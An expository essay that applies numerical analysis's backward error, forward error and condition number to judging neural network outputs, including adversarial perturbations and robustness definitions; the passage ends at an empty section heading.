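# Judging a model's output by whether it is exact for a nearby input

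## What are backward error, forward error and conditioning?

Numerical analysis studies methods for computing answers to mathematical problems that involve continuous quantities, such as solving equations or evaluating integrals. Most of the computed answers are slightly wrong, because a computer stores only a limited number of digits and has to stop infinite processes after finitely many steps. Analysts measure this error in two ways. Forward error is the distance between the computed answer and the correct one. Backward error is the size of the smallest change to the input that would make the computed answer exactly correct. The condition number connects the two by measuring how much the correct answer changes when the input changes slightly. These ideas were developed between the 1940s and the 1960s in work on large systems of equations, but they require only an input, an output and a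 rule for what the output should have been, so they can also be applied to neural networks.

### The ingredients

The model being judged is a function h that takes an input x and returns an output h(x). It could be an image classifier that takes a photograph and returns the label "cat", or a network that takes the data of a physical equation and returns a predicted solution. In the small example below, h is a calculator routine.

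The reference function, f, gives the right output f(x) for each input x. For square roots, we know f exactly. For photographs, we may know f only for the pictures people have labelled, and for some questions people disagree about the right output, so the choice of f for a learned model needs to be justified.

The input metric, d, measures how far apart two inputs are. For two numbers, it can be the difference between them. For two photographs, it might be the total change in pixel brightness or the largest change in any one pixel.

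The perturbation set contains the inputs that count as near x. Usually it holds everything within some fixed distance r:

B(x, r) = { x′ : d(x, x′) ≤ r }

### Measuring one mistake from both ends

A standard classroom example comes from Heath (2002), in *Scientific Computing*, a set of lecture slides. Somebody wants the square root of 2, and the routine returns 1.4. The true value is 1.41421…, so

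forward error = |h(x) − f(x)| = |1.4 − 1.41421…| ≈ 0.0142,

or about 1% of the right answer. For the backward error, leave the answer alone and look for the question it fits. Since 1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96, the number 1.4 is the exact square root of 1.96. The input would have had to move from 2 to 1.96, a distance of 0.04, or 2% of the original input. In general,

backward error = min { d(x, x′) : f(x′) = h(x) }.

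The relative backward error is the backward error divided by the size of the input. For vectors, Higham (2020) defines it in *What Is Backward Error?* as the smallest ε for which the answer equals f(x + Δx) for some Δx with ‖Δx‖ ≤ ε‖x‖, where the double bars stand for length.

The word "smallest" is unnecessary for square roots, because only one number has 1.4 as its root. In other problems, many different inputs often make the same output exact. Take the inner product of two lists, which multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) the right answer is 24. Suppose a program returns 25. Raising the 3 in the first list to 3.25 makes 25 correct and changes that list by 5% of its length. Changing the list to (3.16, 4.12) also makes 25 correct, but changes it by only 4%. This is the minimum if the second list stays fixed, according to a formula that Higham gives,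 which divides the error in the answer by the product of the two lengths and here gives 1/25. If both lists may change, no explicit formula is available. Measuring a backward error therefore always requires deciding which parts of the input may change.

Sometimes no input has the computed output as its exact answer. If f is the non-negative square root, for example, no input gives −1.4. Higham gives a less artificial example, the multiplication table of two lists (their outer product), in which every row is a multiple of every other. Rounding the entries usually destroys that pattern, and then no change to the two lists will reproduce the computed table exactly.

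Anyone can find the backward error of 1.4 by squaring it, without knowing the square root of 2. The forward error is harder to find, because anyone who could compute it exactly would already have the right answer and wouldn't need 1.4. *How good is your answer?*, a one-page teaching note, gives this as the main reason for starting with backward error. It recommends first replacing the question "is this answer close to the right one?" with the weaker question "is this answer right for some problem close to mine?" People can often answer the weaker question by analysing the method or computing one extra quantity.

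The definitions also apply regardless of how the answer was produced. Rounding is the usual source of error in numerical work, but Heath applies the same definitions to a routine that computes the cosine as 1 − x²/2, the first two terms of an infinite series. At x = 1 the routine returns 0.5, while the right answer is about 0.5403. The exact cosine of 1.0472 is 0.5, so the backward error is 0.0472, all of it from cutting off the series. *Adversarial attacks via backward error analysis* applies the minimisation to deep neural networks. With the network in place of f, the minimisation yields adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input that make the network give a wrong output.

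### The condition number

In the square-root example a 2% error on the input side went with a 1% error on the output side. A little calculus shows why. If the input moves from x to x + Δx and the move is small, the right answer moves by about f′(x)Δx, where f′ is the slope of f. Dividing by f(x) turns this into a relative change, and multiplying and dividing by x gives

[f(x + Δx) − f(x)] / f(x) ≈ [x f′(x) / f(x)] × [Δx / x].

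The absolute value of the first factor on the right is the condition number. The slope of √x is 1/(2√x), so its condition number is x × 1/(2√x) ÷ √x = 1/2, whatever x is, and taking a square root halves small relative errors in the input.

With several inputs and outputs the direction of the change matters as well, and the definition takes the worst one. Higham (2020), in *What Is a Condition Number?*, defines

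cond(f, x) = lim (ε → 0) of the largest value of ‖f(x + Δx) − f(x)‖ / (ε‖f(x)‖), over all Δx with ‖Δx‖ ≤ ε‖x‖.

From this follows the rule of thumb that ties the three quantities together:

relative forward error ≲ condition number × relative backward error.

The wavy sign means "at most about". For a function of one variable, the two sides are nearly equal. With many variables, the left side can be far smaller, because the change in the input may be in a direction along which f barely changes.

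The rule is only approximate. For the answer 1.4 it gives a maximum relative forward error of 1/2 × 2% = 1%, but a more careful calculation gives 1.005%. The two differ because the rule uses the slope of f, which treats f as a straight line, and the square root is curved. The full bound covers the difference with a further term, roughly the size of the backward error squared, which shrinks quickly as answers improve. For example, the fraction 17/12, which *A random walk through experimental mathematics (2018)* uses for the same lesson, is the exact root of 2 + 1/144. Its relative backward error is 0.347% and its relative forward error is 0.173%, very close to half.

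Unlike a problem with a condition number of 1/2, the tangent near a right angle is very sensitive to small changes in its input, and Heath gives figures for it. The tangent of 1.57079 is about 158,058, and the tangent of 1.57078 is about 61,249. If a routine returns the second number when the user asked for the first, its relative backward error is about 0.0006%, which most people would consider excellent, but its answer is 61% too low. The condition number at 1.57079 is about 248,000.

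The rule of thumb is also inaccurate in this example. Multiplying the condition number by the backward error gives a predicted error of around 158%, but the real error is 61%. If the inputs are swapped, so that the user asks for the tangent of 1.57078 and gets that of 1.57079, the predicted error is 61% and the real error is 158%. The rule treats the function as a straight line between the two inputs, and that approximation is poor here even though the backward error looks tiny. The rule is reliable only when the product of the condition number and the backward error is small.

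The condition number depends on f, on x and on how size is measured. It does not depend on the model h, so a better algorithm cannot lower it.

### Where the idea came from

In the mid-1940s, the people planning the first electronic computers wanted to use them to solve large systems of linear equations, and many experts expected the attempt to fail. The textbook method, Gaussian elimination, removes one unknown at a time, and each step rounds numbers that earlier steps have already rounded. The statistician Harold Hotelling had argued that solving n equations might require n × log₁₀ 4 extra digits, or about sixty for a hundred equations.

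James Wilkinson (1970), in *Some Comments from a Numerical Analyst*, recalled a wartime experience that did not fit this pessimism. He had solved twelve equations on a desk calculator, carrying ten decimal digits. By the last step he had lost four leading digits, and he was sure that his solution could have at most six correct figures. When he substituted it into the original equations, the two sides agreed to all ten digits. This baffled him, but he told his superior that he had "the exact solution" for a right-hand side that differed from the given one only in the tenth figure.

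Wilkinson was describing a backward error before he had a name for it. If six figures was the correct estimate, an error in the tenth figure of the input had become an error in about the sixth figure of the answer, which implies a condition number of very roughly ten thousand. Elimination had performed almost perfectly, and the digits were lost because the equations were sensitive to small changes in the input. After the war the same thing happened with eighteen equations at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, where Wilkinson worked with Leslie Fox, Charles Goodwin and Alan Turing, although Turing had expected failure.

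Two papers then did much to lift the pessimism. The first, *Numerical Inverting of Matrices of High Order* (von Neumann and Goldstine, 1947), separated four sources of error: simplifications in the mathematical description, mistakes in the observed data, the replacement of infinite processes by finite ones, and the round-off "noise" that enters with nearly every operation. How far the result can move when the data move within given limits depends on the problem, while round-off comes from the computation. Von Neumann and Goldstine estimated that inverting matrices (square tables of numbers) with 15, 50 and 150 rows would usually lose 8, 10 and 12 decimal digits, so the estimated error grew much more slowly than exponentially.

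Turing (1948), in *Rounding-off Errors in Matrix Processes*, similarly concluded that the errors in elimination are normally moderate and that Hotelling's estimate is far too pessimistic in all normal cases. Turing also pointed out that the inverse of a matrix shows at once how sensitive the solution is to small changes in the data. *Who Invented the Matrix Condition Number?* (Higham, 2019) cites Wilkinson, who credited Turing with the term "condition number". Before the term existed, a calculating machine from 1933 could not handle ill-conditioned equations and made a sharp whistle when it failed to settle.

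It is less clear how far Turing reasoned in terms of backward error. A summary that Dopico (2012) quotes in *Turing and Gaussian elimination* credits him with using backward error ideas. But *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI (2026)* describes his treatment of one method as bounding the errors in individual computed quantities, which sounds more like forward analysis.

Wilkinson himself gave von Neumann and Goldstine the credit for the first backward error analysis, while remarking that their paper was "not exactly bedtime reading". He was slow to see the general tool in his own results. Hammarling and Higham trace his recognition of it to eigenvalue problems on the PILOT ACE, the laboratory's early computer. An eigenvalue λ of a matrix A and its eigenvector v satisfy Av = λv. Wilkinson computed approximate pairs and then the residual, r = Av − λv, which is what remains when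 the approximate pair goes back into the equation. The residuals were remarkably small. If v has length 1, then vᵀv = 1 and a line of algebra gives

(A − rvᵀ)v = Av − r = λv.

So the computed pair is exact for the matrix A − rvᵀ, and the distance from that matrix to A is the size of r. Wilkinson could now calculate this small backward error from his own output, and he built his 1963 book on rounding errors around the method.

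Wilkinson (1968), in *A survey of error analysis of matrix algorithms*, wrote that the advantage of backward error analysis is that it puts the errors of the computation "on the same footing as errors in the data". It separates the backward error, which comes from the algorithm, from the condition number, which is a property of the problem. Without this distinction, a user who sees a bad result cannot tell whether the algorithm or the problem is the cause. *How good is your answer?* describes a hypothetical method that rounds the data to fit the machine, solves the rounded problem perfectly and rounds the result. Even that method only solves a nearby problem, and its answer can be far off if the problem is badly conditioned, but it would be odd to call the method faulty for that. Whether a user should accept the answer is a separate question that depends partly on how accurately the input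 was known.

### Some nearby input, or every nearby input

Research on the reliability of neural networks has a different way of using nearby inputs. A robustness certificate, in the sense that matters here, is a proof that a model's output stays the same throughout a perturbation set. Set side by side, the two statements about an output h(x) are:

- Backward error of at most r: for **some** x′ in B(x, r), f(x′) = h(x).
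- Robustness certificate at radius r: for **every** x′ in B(x, r), h(x′) = h(x).

With x = 2 and r = 0.05, the perturbation set runs from 1.95 to 2.05. The first statement holds for the answer 1.4, because 1.96 lies in that interval and its square root is exactly 1.4. The second requires a proof that the routine returns 1.4 for every number in the interval.

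## When does being right for a nearby input make an answer acceptable?

Numerical analysts often accept an answer because it is exact for an input very close to the one the user supplied, even when they cannot say how far it is from the right answer. Their justification depends on the input being uncertain:

1. The user knows the input only to within some uncertainty. The recorded value is x, but the true value could be anything in a set around x.
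2. The computed answer is exactly right for some input x′ in that set.
3. So x′ could be the true input, and nobody can tell from the data that the answer is wrong.

A University of Oxford lecture argues that because the input is usually inexact anyway, the answer for x′ approximates the truth just as well as the answer for x. The philosopher Fillion (2023) puts this more strongly in the lecture slides *The semantics and epistemology of accuracy + the epistemology of computational error*. If the change from x to x′ is smaller than the perturbations already present in the modelling, the answer "must be considered completely satisfactory".

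An answer that is exact for a nearby input x′ may not be quite as good as the exact answer for the recorded input x. If the true input and x′ both lie within a distance r of x, they could be on opposite sides of it and up to 2r apart, while x is at most r from the true input. With a backward error of r/10, x′ is at most 1.1r from the true input. This is a good reason to set the tolerance, the largest backward error at which one still accepts an answer, well below the uncertainty.

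### Is the input really uncertain?

The input is usually uncertain, because measurements are inexact and equations leave things out. Fillion quotes the numerical analyst Robert Corless as saying that the problem as specified is usually "merely one representative out of an infinite class of mathematical models". *On the epistemological analysis of modeling and computational error* (Fillion and Corless, 2014) builds on this idea and describes measures of computational error that a scientist can interpret entirely as modelling error.

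Fillion's slides show how this works for a differential equation, x′(t) = f(t, x). A numerical method returns an approximate path. Putting that path back into the equation leaves a residual Δ(t), so the path is an exact solution of x′(t) = f(t, x) + Δ(t). The extra term has the same form as a small force omitted from the model. A physicist who has already ignored air resistance has little reason to object to a Δ(t) that is much smaller. Fillion and the philosopher Robert Moir apply the idea to idealised models in *Explanation and abstraction from a backward-error analytic perspective*. They claim that backward error and conditioning together give an objective criterion for which neighbouring models are just as good as the exact one.

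Being right for a nearby input may not be enough when the input is exact. Fillion gives the example of 1.0 × 10⁸ + 3. If the first number is a measurement with two significant figures, the right answer is 1.0 × 10⁸, because the 3 is far smaller than the measurement's uncertainty. But if it is a count of exactly one hundred million tickets, the right answer is 100,000,003. The numerals are the same in both cases, so choosing the right answer requires knowing where they came from.

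### Two equations with very different answers

Consider the system

p + q = 2
p + 1.0001q = 2.0001

The solution is p = 1, q = 1. Suppose a routine returns p = 2, q = 0 instead. Substituting these values into the left-hand sides gives 2 and 2, so (2, 0) is the exact solution for the right-hand side (2, 2). This differs from the original right-hand side only by 0.0001 in the second equation.

Now suppose that the coefficients are exact and that the numbers on the right are measurements, good to three decimals. Each could be off by 0.0005, which is more than the difference between 2.0001 and 2, so (2, 0) is defensible, but so are many other answers. If the first true value is exactly 2 and the second is anywhere between 1.9996 and 2.0006, q can be anything from −4 to 6, with p = 2 − q. A user who defends (2, 0) has to admit that the measurements determine the sum p + q, which is 2 to within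 0.0005, but barely constrain p and q separately.

The situation is worse if the coefficients are also accurate to only three decimals, because 1.0001 could then really be 1, and the two equations might be the same or contradict each other.

If all the numbers are exact, (2, 0) is wrong. Both unknowns are off by 100%, and the tiny backward error doesn't make the answer acceptable.

### Measuring the backward error of a linear system

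For a system Ay = b there is a formula for the backward error, so nobody has to search for the nearby problem. *Backward error and condition number of linear systems of equations* defines the backward error of a computed solution ŷ as the smallest ε for which

(A + ΔA)ŷ = b + Δb, with ‖ΔA‖ ≤ ε‖A‖ and ‖Δb‖ ≤ ε‖b‖.

The Rigal–Gaches formula gives its value:

ε = ‖b − Aŷ‖ / (‖A‖ ‖ŷ‖ + ‖b‖).

The residual b − Aŷ equals ΔAŷ − Δb, so its length is at most ε(‖A‖‖ŷ‖ + ‖b‖). Therefore, ε must be at least ‖b − Aŷ‖/(‖A‖‖ŷ‖ + ‖b‖). The rest of the proof constructs changes that reach this bound. If we measure a vector by its largest entry and a matrix by its largest row sum, ignoring signs, the bound for (2, 0) is 0.0001/6.0003, or about 0.0017%. One way to reach it is to raise the first coefficient of the second equation from 1 to 1.0000333 and lower the right-hand side from 2.0001 to 2.0000667.

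That calculation changes a coefficient, which is no use to someone whose coefficients are exact. In 1964 Oettli and Prager obtained a componentwise version that deals with this. As *Componentwise Perturbation Theory* explains, the user supplies a separate allowance for each coefficient, in a table E, and for each entry of the right-hand side, in a list f. The backward error is then the largest value, over the equations i, of

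|b − Aŷ|ᵢ / (E|ŷ| + f)ᵢ.

This can test the second premise directly. E is zero because the coefficients are exact, and both entries of f are 0.0005. The result for (2, 0) is 0.0001/0.0005 = 0.2, so the answer is exact for data that differ from the given data by at most a fifth of the allowed uncertainty. Any value up to 1 would satisfy the premise.

The choice of allowances matters because a single overall length can mislead. HP's *Is backward error analysis a good idea*, a sceptical passage in the manual for Hewlett-Packard's 15C calculator, follows an example of this. The calculator inverts a certain matrix almost perfectly, returning 9.6 × 10⁻¹¹ in place of a zero. A change of units only multiplies the rows and columns by powers of ten, but it can drastically alter how good such a result looks.

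### When no nearby input exists

Some outputs, such as −1.4 for a square root, are not exact for any input. Kellison (2025), in *Type-Based Approaches to Rounding Error Analysis*, lists this among the challenges of backward error analysis. Even very accurate answers can have this problem. If a routine returns 1.0000001 for the sine of 90 degrees, its forward error is only one part in ten million, but no angle has a sine above 1.

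A rounded outer product, the multiplication table of two lists, has the same problem on a larger scale. Slides from the University of Pisa show the product of (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6) with exaggerated rounding errors, which give the rows (4.01, 4.99, 6.01), (7.99, 10.01, 12.02) and (11.98, 15.02, 17.97). The ratios of the second row to the first should all be equal, but they are 1.993, 2.006 and 2.000. Higham (2020) explains in *What is Numerical Stability?* that this is hard to avoid because a table of two lists of length n contains n² independent rounding errors. For n = 100, there are 10,000 errors but only 200 numbers in the two lists to adjust.

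Rejecting these answers would be silly, since no entry in the Pisa table is off by more than 0.03. The usual reply is to allow a small change in the output as well. An algorithm has mixed backward–forward stability if its answer ŷ always satisfies

ŷ + Δy = f(x + Δx)

with both changes small. In Higham's words, it gives "almost the right answer for a slightly perturbed input". Lowering 1.0000001 to 1 makes it the exact sine of 90 degrees, and moving each entry of the table by at most 0.03 makes it the exact product of the original lists.

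Both answers pass this test, but uncertainty in the input can justify only Δx. The user needs another reason to tolerate Δy, for example that the machine could not have stored the right answer any more precisely. The forward error is now roughly the size of Δy plus the size of Δx multiplied by the condition number.

### When the nearby input is impossible

Sometimes the nearby input cannot be the true one because it violates something the user knows about the problem. In suitable units, a magnetic field exerts a force (v₂, −v₁) on a charged particle moving with velocity (v₁, v₂). The force is always at right angles to the motion, so the field never changes the particle's speed. Suppose the user knows that the force is exactly (1, 0) and wants the velocity. The right answer is (0, 1), but a routine returns (0.001, 1).

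If we may change the coefficients freely, the ordinary backward error is small, about 0.1%, because replacing the law by (v₂, −v₁ + 0.001v₂) gives exactly (1, 0) at the computed velocity. But the new term pushes the particle along its path and adds energy, which a magnetic field cannot do. A magnetic force is always at right angles to the velocity, and (1, 0) is not at right angles to the computed velocity, so no magnetic field produces it. The backward error is therefore undefined if we allow only inputs with the right structure.

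The remedy is to search for x′ only among inputs that could actually occur. The backward error under this restriction can never be smaller than the ordinary one, and sometimes the two are equal. For example, the change to the two-equation system above made its table of coefficients unsymmetric, since one off-diagonal entry became 1.0000333 and the other remained 1. If the coefficients have to be symmetric, we can raise the other entry to match. That entry multiplies q, which is zero in the computed answer, so nothing else has to change.

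### When the user needs the answer to the original problem

As with the tangent near a right angle, the user cannot tell from the backward error alone how wrong the answer is. In the two-equation system, (0.99995, 0.99995) leaves a largest residual of about 0.0001, practically the same as (2, 0), but the first answer is off by 0.005% and the second by 100%. By the bounds in *Right-Hand Side and Conditioning of Linear Systems*, a residual of that size is compatible with any relative error between about 0.005% and 200%, so the two answers are close to the ends of the possible range. The range is this wide because the condition number is about 40,000.

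Carrying more digits can bring the user closer to (1, 1) if the data are exact, but not if they are uncertain, because the input then lacks the information needed to determine the answer more accurately.

Fillion's slides contain two different standards. Under the first, an answer is completely satisfactory once its backward error is below the uncertainty. The second is a five-step method: compute an answer, find its residual, turn the residual into a backward error, compare that with the modelling error and the uncertainty, and examine the conditioning. The answer is then satisfactory if the backward error is small *and* the problem is well conditioned. With data to three decimals, (2, 0) meets the first standard but not the second. I think the first is best read as a standard for the algorithm, which did as well as the data allowed. The second comes closer to what a user should want to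 know.

Fletcher, in *The Principle of Stability*, sets a stricter requirement than either. We may infer that the world has some property because a model has it only if all sufficiently similar models have it too. By that rule, we may conclude from the measurements that p + q is about 2, but not that p is 2, since nearby right-hand sides give quite different values of p. A small backward error shows only that *some* nearby input gives the computed answer, while Fletcher's rule requires the property to hold for all nearby models.

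If a problem is conditioned well enough that the right answer barely changes across the whole set of possible inputs, an answer that is exact for one of them is nearly right for all of them, including the true one. Moir's *Effective Validity* (2019) tries to build this kind of reasoning into logic by proposing a broader notion of validity for the approximate inferences of applied mathematics. Its subtitle restricts the project to stable inferences.

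### When programs run in sequence

Most programs are built from smaller ones, and small backward errors in the parts do not guarantee a small backward error in the whole. Zielinski and Hsu (2026), in *Synthesizing Backward Error Bounds, Backward*, explain why the obvious proof fails. Suppose one program passes its output to another. The second program's answer is exact for a value slightly different from the one it received. To finish the proof, we need an original input for which the first program's exact output is that slightly different value. The first program's guarantee covers only the value it produced, so there may be no such input.

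A similar problem arises when a calculation uses the same number more than once. Each product in the Pisa table, taken alone, is exact for slightly changed factors. But if the second list stays fixed, the entry 4.01 is exact only if the 1 in the first list becomes 1.0025, and the entry 4.99 is exact only if that same 1 becomes 0.998. No single change to the 1 therefore makes both entries exact.

The Sherman–Morrison formula, which dates back at least to 1944, is a practical case. It updates the solution of a linear system after a simple change to the coefficients. Suppose the 1.0001 in our system becomes 2.0001 and the right-hand side becomes (2, 3.0001). The new system is well conditioned, with solution (1, 1). The formula solves two systems with the *old* coefficients, one with right-hand side (2, 3.0001) and one with (0, 1), and combines their solutions z and w:

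answer = z − [z₂ / (1 + w₂)] w.

Without errors, z is (−9999, 10001) and w is (−10000, 10000), and the large numbers cancel to leave (1, 1). If the first solve is exact for a coefficient of 1.00011 instead of 1.0001, a backward error of at most 0.0005%, and everything else is perfect, the combined answer is about (1.091, 0.909). Its backward error for the new system is 1.4%, nearly three thousand times larger. Hashemi and Nakatsukasa (2025) show in *Instability of the Sherman-Morrison formula and stabilization by iterative refinement* that the formula is unstable in a scenario they describe as increasingly common in scientific computing. Their remedy, iterative refinement, computes the answer's residual, solves for a correction and adds it to the answer.

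Some recent software can prove that a combination of backward stable programs is itself backward stable. *BEAN* (Kellison, Zielinski and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language, Bean, that accepts a program only if it can derive a bound on the program's backward error. Bean relies on the fact that two backward stable programs remain stable in combination if they do not both assign backward error to the same variable. For the inner product of two lists of length two, it derives a bound of 1.5 rounding errors on each entry, where one rounding error is about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ in standard double precision. The bound holds even when the lists are perpendicular, so that the right answer is zero and the relative forward error can be arbitrarily large.

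Bean's condition excludes many stable programs. For example, Bean rejects √(a² + b²), the length of a vector, because a and b each appear twice and Bean's rules cannot handle square roots. Zielinski and Hsu replace the condition with a stronger guarantee for each part of a program. A part must have a nearby exact input for its output and for every value within a stated distance of that output, which leaves room for the errors of later parts. They also allow a program to reuse a variable if every use requires the same change to it.

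For the vector length, the bounds build up from the last operation to the first. The rounding error in the square root is equivalent to two rounding errors in the sum, because squaring doubles a small relative change. The addition brings the total to three on each square, and the multiplication brings it to four. Four rounding errors in a square are equivalent to two in the number being squared, so the computed length is exact for a vector whose entries differ from a and b by at most about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ in relative terms.

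Zielinski and Hsu's tool, eggshel, searches for such proofs automatically, and they prove that the bounds it finds are correct. If a search fails, the program may be unstable, or the proof may need rules the tool lacks. No search can succeed for the outer product, because in general there is no nearby input for which the computed answer is exact.

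## Which reference function should a learned model's output be compared with?

In the numerical examples so far, a formula or an equation defined the right answer. People train image classifiers on labelled photographs because nobody can write down a rule for which arrays of pixel values are pictures of cats. But measuring an output's backward error still requires a reference function f. Knowing the right label for x is not enough, because the backward error is the distance from x to the nearest input x′ at which f gives the model's output. So f must also give answers at inputs near x, most of which nobody has labelled.

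### Four candidates

The obvious reference for a classifier is human judgement. But a labelled test set records that judgement only at the test inputs, which can leave the correct outputs for nearby inputs completely undetermined. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, give an example in which the inputs are lists of zeros and ones. The first two entries are equal in every list in the data, and every label fits both a rule that returns the first entry and a rule that returns the second. If an input begins 1, 1 and we change the first entry to 0, the two rules disagree. More data from the same source would never show which rule is the reference.

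The solution is to ask people about the changed inputs too. Learning theorists call such a question a membership query. People can't always give a useful answer. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) cites a 1992 experiment in which a learning algorithm generated handwritten characters for people to label, and the characters often looked meaningless to them. A later proposal allows questions only about inputs close to real examples. Measuring backward error requires answers about exactly these inputs, and people can usually give them, since a photograph of a dog with slightly altered pixels still looks like a dog.

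A written specification can serve as the reference function because it can define the right answer for every input. Suppose a lender's rule is to approve an application if three conditions all hold. The rule gives an answer for every combination of conditions, and the backward error of a wrong answer is the smallest number of conditions that would have to change to make it right. But such specifications exist only for tasks that people already know how to describe, which excludes most of the tasks they train image classifiers to do.

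For a model that replaces a computationally demanding physical simulation, the simulator can be the reference. It gives an answer at any input on which it runs, with one run per input. If a run at distance 0.03 from x produces the model's output, the backward error is at most 0.03. Proving that no closer input produces the same output requires an argument about all closer inputs, since no finite number of runs covers them. The simulator also has numerical errors, so a model output that matches it is only as accurate as the simulator.

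The last candidate is the model itself, evaluated without rounding. Its stored weights define a formula that has a value at every input, and Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues (2025) use this formula as the reference in *Deterministic and probabilistic rounding error analysis of neural networks in floating-point arithmetic*. The condition "without rounding" is needed because the model's computed outputs don't define a single function until the arithmetic is specified. Neural network programs use linear algebra libraries, such as Intel MKL or Apple Accelerate, whose arithmetic differs slightly. In *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends*, Möller and colleagues (2025) construct inputs for which the same model gives conflicting predictions depending on the library.

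Of the four reference functions, only the exact-arithmetic model is always available at every nearby input. However, it is also the only one that can't be used to check whether the picture shows a cat.

### When the model is its own reference

If f is the network itself and rounding has not changed the label, the returned label has a backward error of zero, because it is exact for the input x. The interesting quantity is the backward error of a different label c:

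min { d(x, x′) : h(x′) = c }.

This is the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation with target c, meaning the smallest change to the input that makes the network return c. The minimum of this size over all the other labels is the shortest distance at which the network's label changes.

That distance is often tiny. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes pairs of inputs that look identical to people but receive different labels, a phenomenon that researchers first observed in 2013. So although a small backward error is a reason to accept a linear solver's answer, for a classifier judged against itself it means that a small change to the input can produce a wrong label.

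*Adversarial Ink* (Beerens and Higham, 2023) shows a handwritten 7 that a small network labels correctly. (This is Desmond Higham; the definitions in the earlier sections come from Nicholas Higham.) After a slight change to the ink, the picture still looks like a 7, but the network labels it an 8. The answer "8" for the original picture therefore has a small backward error if the network is the reference. The backward error is much larger if human judgement is the reference, because someone would have to close the loops of the figure before people called it an 8. Anyone who accepted answers because their backward error relative to the network was small would accept "8" for a clear 7.

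The connection between backward error and adversarial attacks goes back to a technical report of 2021 by Théo Beuzeville and five co-authors, *Adversarial attacks via backward error analysis*. Beerens and Higham describe its method in detail. A classifier computes a score for each class and returns the class with the highest score. Near x, the scores change roughly in proportion to the change in the input:

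F(x + Δx) ≈ F(x) + AΔx,

where F(x) is the list of scores and A, the Jacobian, is the table of slopes of each score with respect to each pixel. The method looks for the shortest Δx that makes the target's score the highest according to this approximation. With only two classes, cat and dog, the length of that change is

‖Δx‖ = (cat score − dog score) / (length of the slope of their difference).

If the scores are 3 and 1 and the slope has length 10, the predicted perturbation has length 0.2.

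Real networks are nonlinear, so a change of length 0.2 may be too small or too large. The method therefore keeps only the direction of Δx. It tries increasing multiples of Δx, clipping any pixel that leaves the allowed brightness range, until the network returns the target label. A second version takes small steps and recomputes the slopes after each one.

The 2021 report claims that its attacks are optimal by construction and therefore smaller than those of existing gradient-based methods. On Beerens and Higham's account, the attacks are optimal for the straight-line approximation, not for the network itself. Later papers by several of the same researchers are more cautious. Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial attacks via Sequential Quadratic Programming*, write that the original minimisation is in general "too complex to be solved directly", and the 2025 paper on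 rounding treats the exact backward error as a quantity one can only approximate.

When the model is its own reference, a successful attack gives an upper bound on the backward error. If a change of size 0.25 turns "cat" into "dog", the backward error of "dog" is at most 0.25. A robustness certificate gives a lower bound. If the network returns "cat" throughout the perturbation set of radius 0.1, every other label has a backward error above 0.1. Attacks and certificates therefore bound the same quantity from opposite sides, and neither bound depends on the correct label.

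### What should the output at a nearby input match?

Researchers on adversarial examples have also used different references. To decide whether a slightly changed version x′ of a test input x counts against the model, they must compare the model's output h(x′) with a reference value. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three such comparisons in the literature.

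| Definition | x′ counts against the model if | Reference needed |
|---|---|---|
| Error region | h(x′) ≠ f(x′) | f throughout the perturbation set |
| Corrupted instance | h(x′) ≠ f(x) | f at the test input only |
| Prediction change | h(x′) ≠ h(x) | none |

For each definition, the risk at radius r is the probability that a randomly drawn test input has such an x′ in its perturbation set. Gourdeau and her co-authors use different names for the first two. Their exact-in-the-ball risk is the error-region risk,

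P( some x′ in B(x, r) has h(x′) ≠ f(x′) ),

and their constant-in-the-ball risk is the corrupted-instance risk,

P( some x′ in B(x, r) has h(x′) ≠ f(x) ).

The word "constant" is slightly misleading. Because x belongs to its own perturbation set, a model must be right at x as well as constant near it to pass. Prediction-change robustness doesn't require the model to be right at x, so a model can pass that test while being wrong everywhere in the set.

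Backward error compares the model's output at the original input, h(x), with the right answer at a nearby input, f(x′), which is the one pairing missing from the table. h(x) needs to equal f(x′) for only one nearby x′.

Diochnos and his co-authors show that the three definitions coincide under two assumptions: the model is right at the test input, so h(x) = f(x), and small changes never alter the right answer, so f(x′) = f(x). Then h(x), f(x) and f(x′) are all the same label, and comparing h(x′) with any of them gives the same result. A reviewer of *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) objected that work on adversarial examples usually concerns changes too small to alter the right answer, and that the new definition adds nothing in that case. The objection is fair for photographs of dogs and boats, but it fails when inputs lie close to a boundary between two right answers.

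Under the lender's rule, the two definitions can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose each of the three conditions holds for half of the applicants, independently, and a small change means changing one condition. A model that follows the rule exactly never makes a mistake, so its exact-in-the-ball risk is 0. But its output changes, as it should, when an applicant who meets all three conditions loses one, or an applicant who meets two gains the third. These cases cover 1/8 + 3/8 = 1/2 of the applicants, so the model's constant-in-the-ball risk is 1/2. A model that rejects everybody has a constant-in-the-ball risk of 1/8, because it fails only for applicants who deserve approval, and an exact-in-the-ball risk of 1/2.

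Gourdeau (2023) proves in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* that every rule of this kind, however many conditions it has, has a higher constant-in-the-ball risk at radius 1 than rejecting everybody. The parity function, which returns 1 if the number of ones in a list is odd, is a more extreme case. Changing any one entry changes the right answer, so the true function has a constant-in-the-ball risk of 1.

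Prediction change can be even more misleading. Suppose the true rule has a single condition, and a model requires that condition and nineteen irrelevant ones. If each condition holds half the time, the model rejects almost every applicant. By a formula that Diochnos and colleagues prove, it takes an average of 10 changed conditions to change the model's output, so the model looks very robust. Yet it is wrong about nearly half of all applicants, and for almost all the others, changing one condition is enough to produce a case it gets wrong. Models like this can come from FIND-S, a textbook learning algorithm, which produces rules with too many conditions for a large set of short true rules.

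The error-region definition handles all these cases properly, but it is the hardest to apply. If there are finitely many inputs, we can in principle ask for the right answer at each one. Gourdeau and colleagues point out that for inputs with continuous values, the check would involve infinitely many points. A search may find a disagreement between h and f, but it cannot confirm that there is none unless we know something else about the two functions, such as a limit on how fast they can change. The corrupted-instance definition needs only the labels that come with the test set. It works even when no reference function exists and the same input sometimes has different labels.

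Gourdeau and her co-authors use the exact-in-the-ball definition but advise choosing according to the problem. In their 2022 paper, they suggest the constant version when the classes are well separated and the exact version when many inputs lie near a boundary.

### A model with two kinds of mistake

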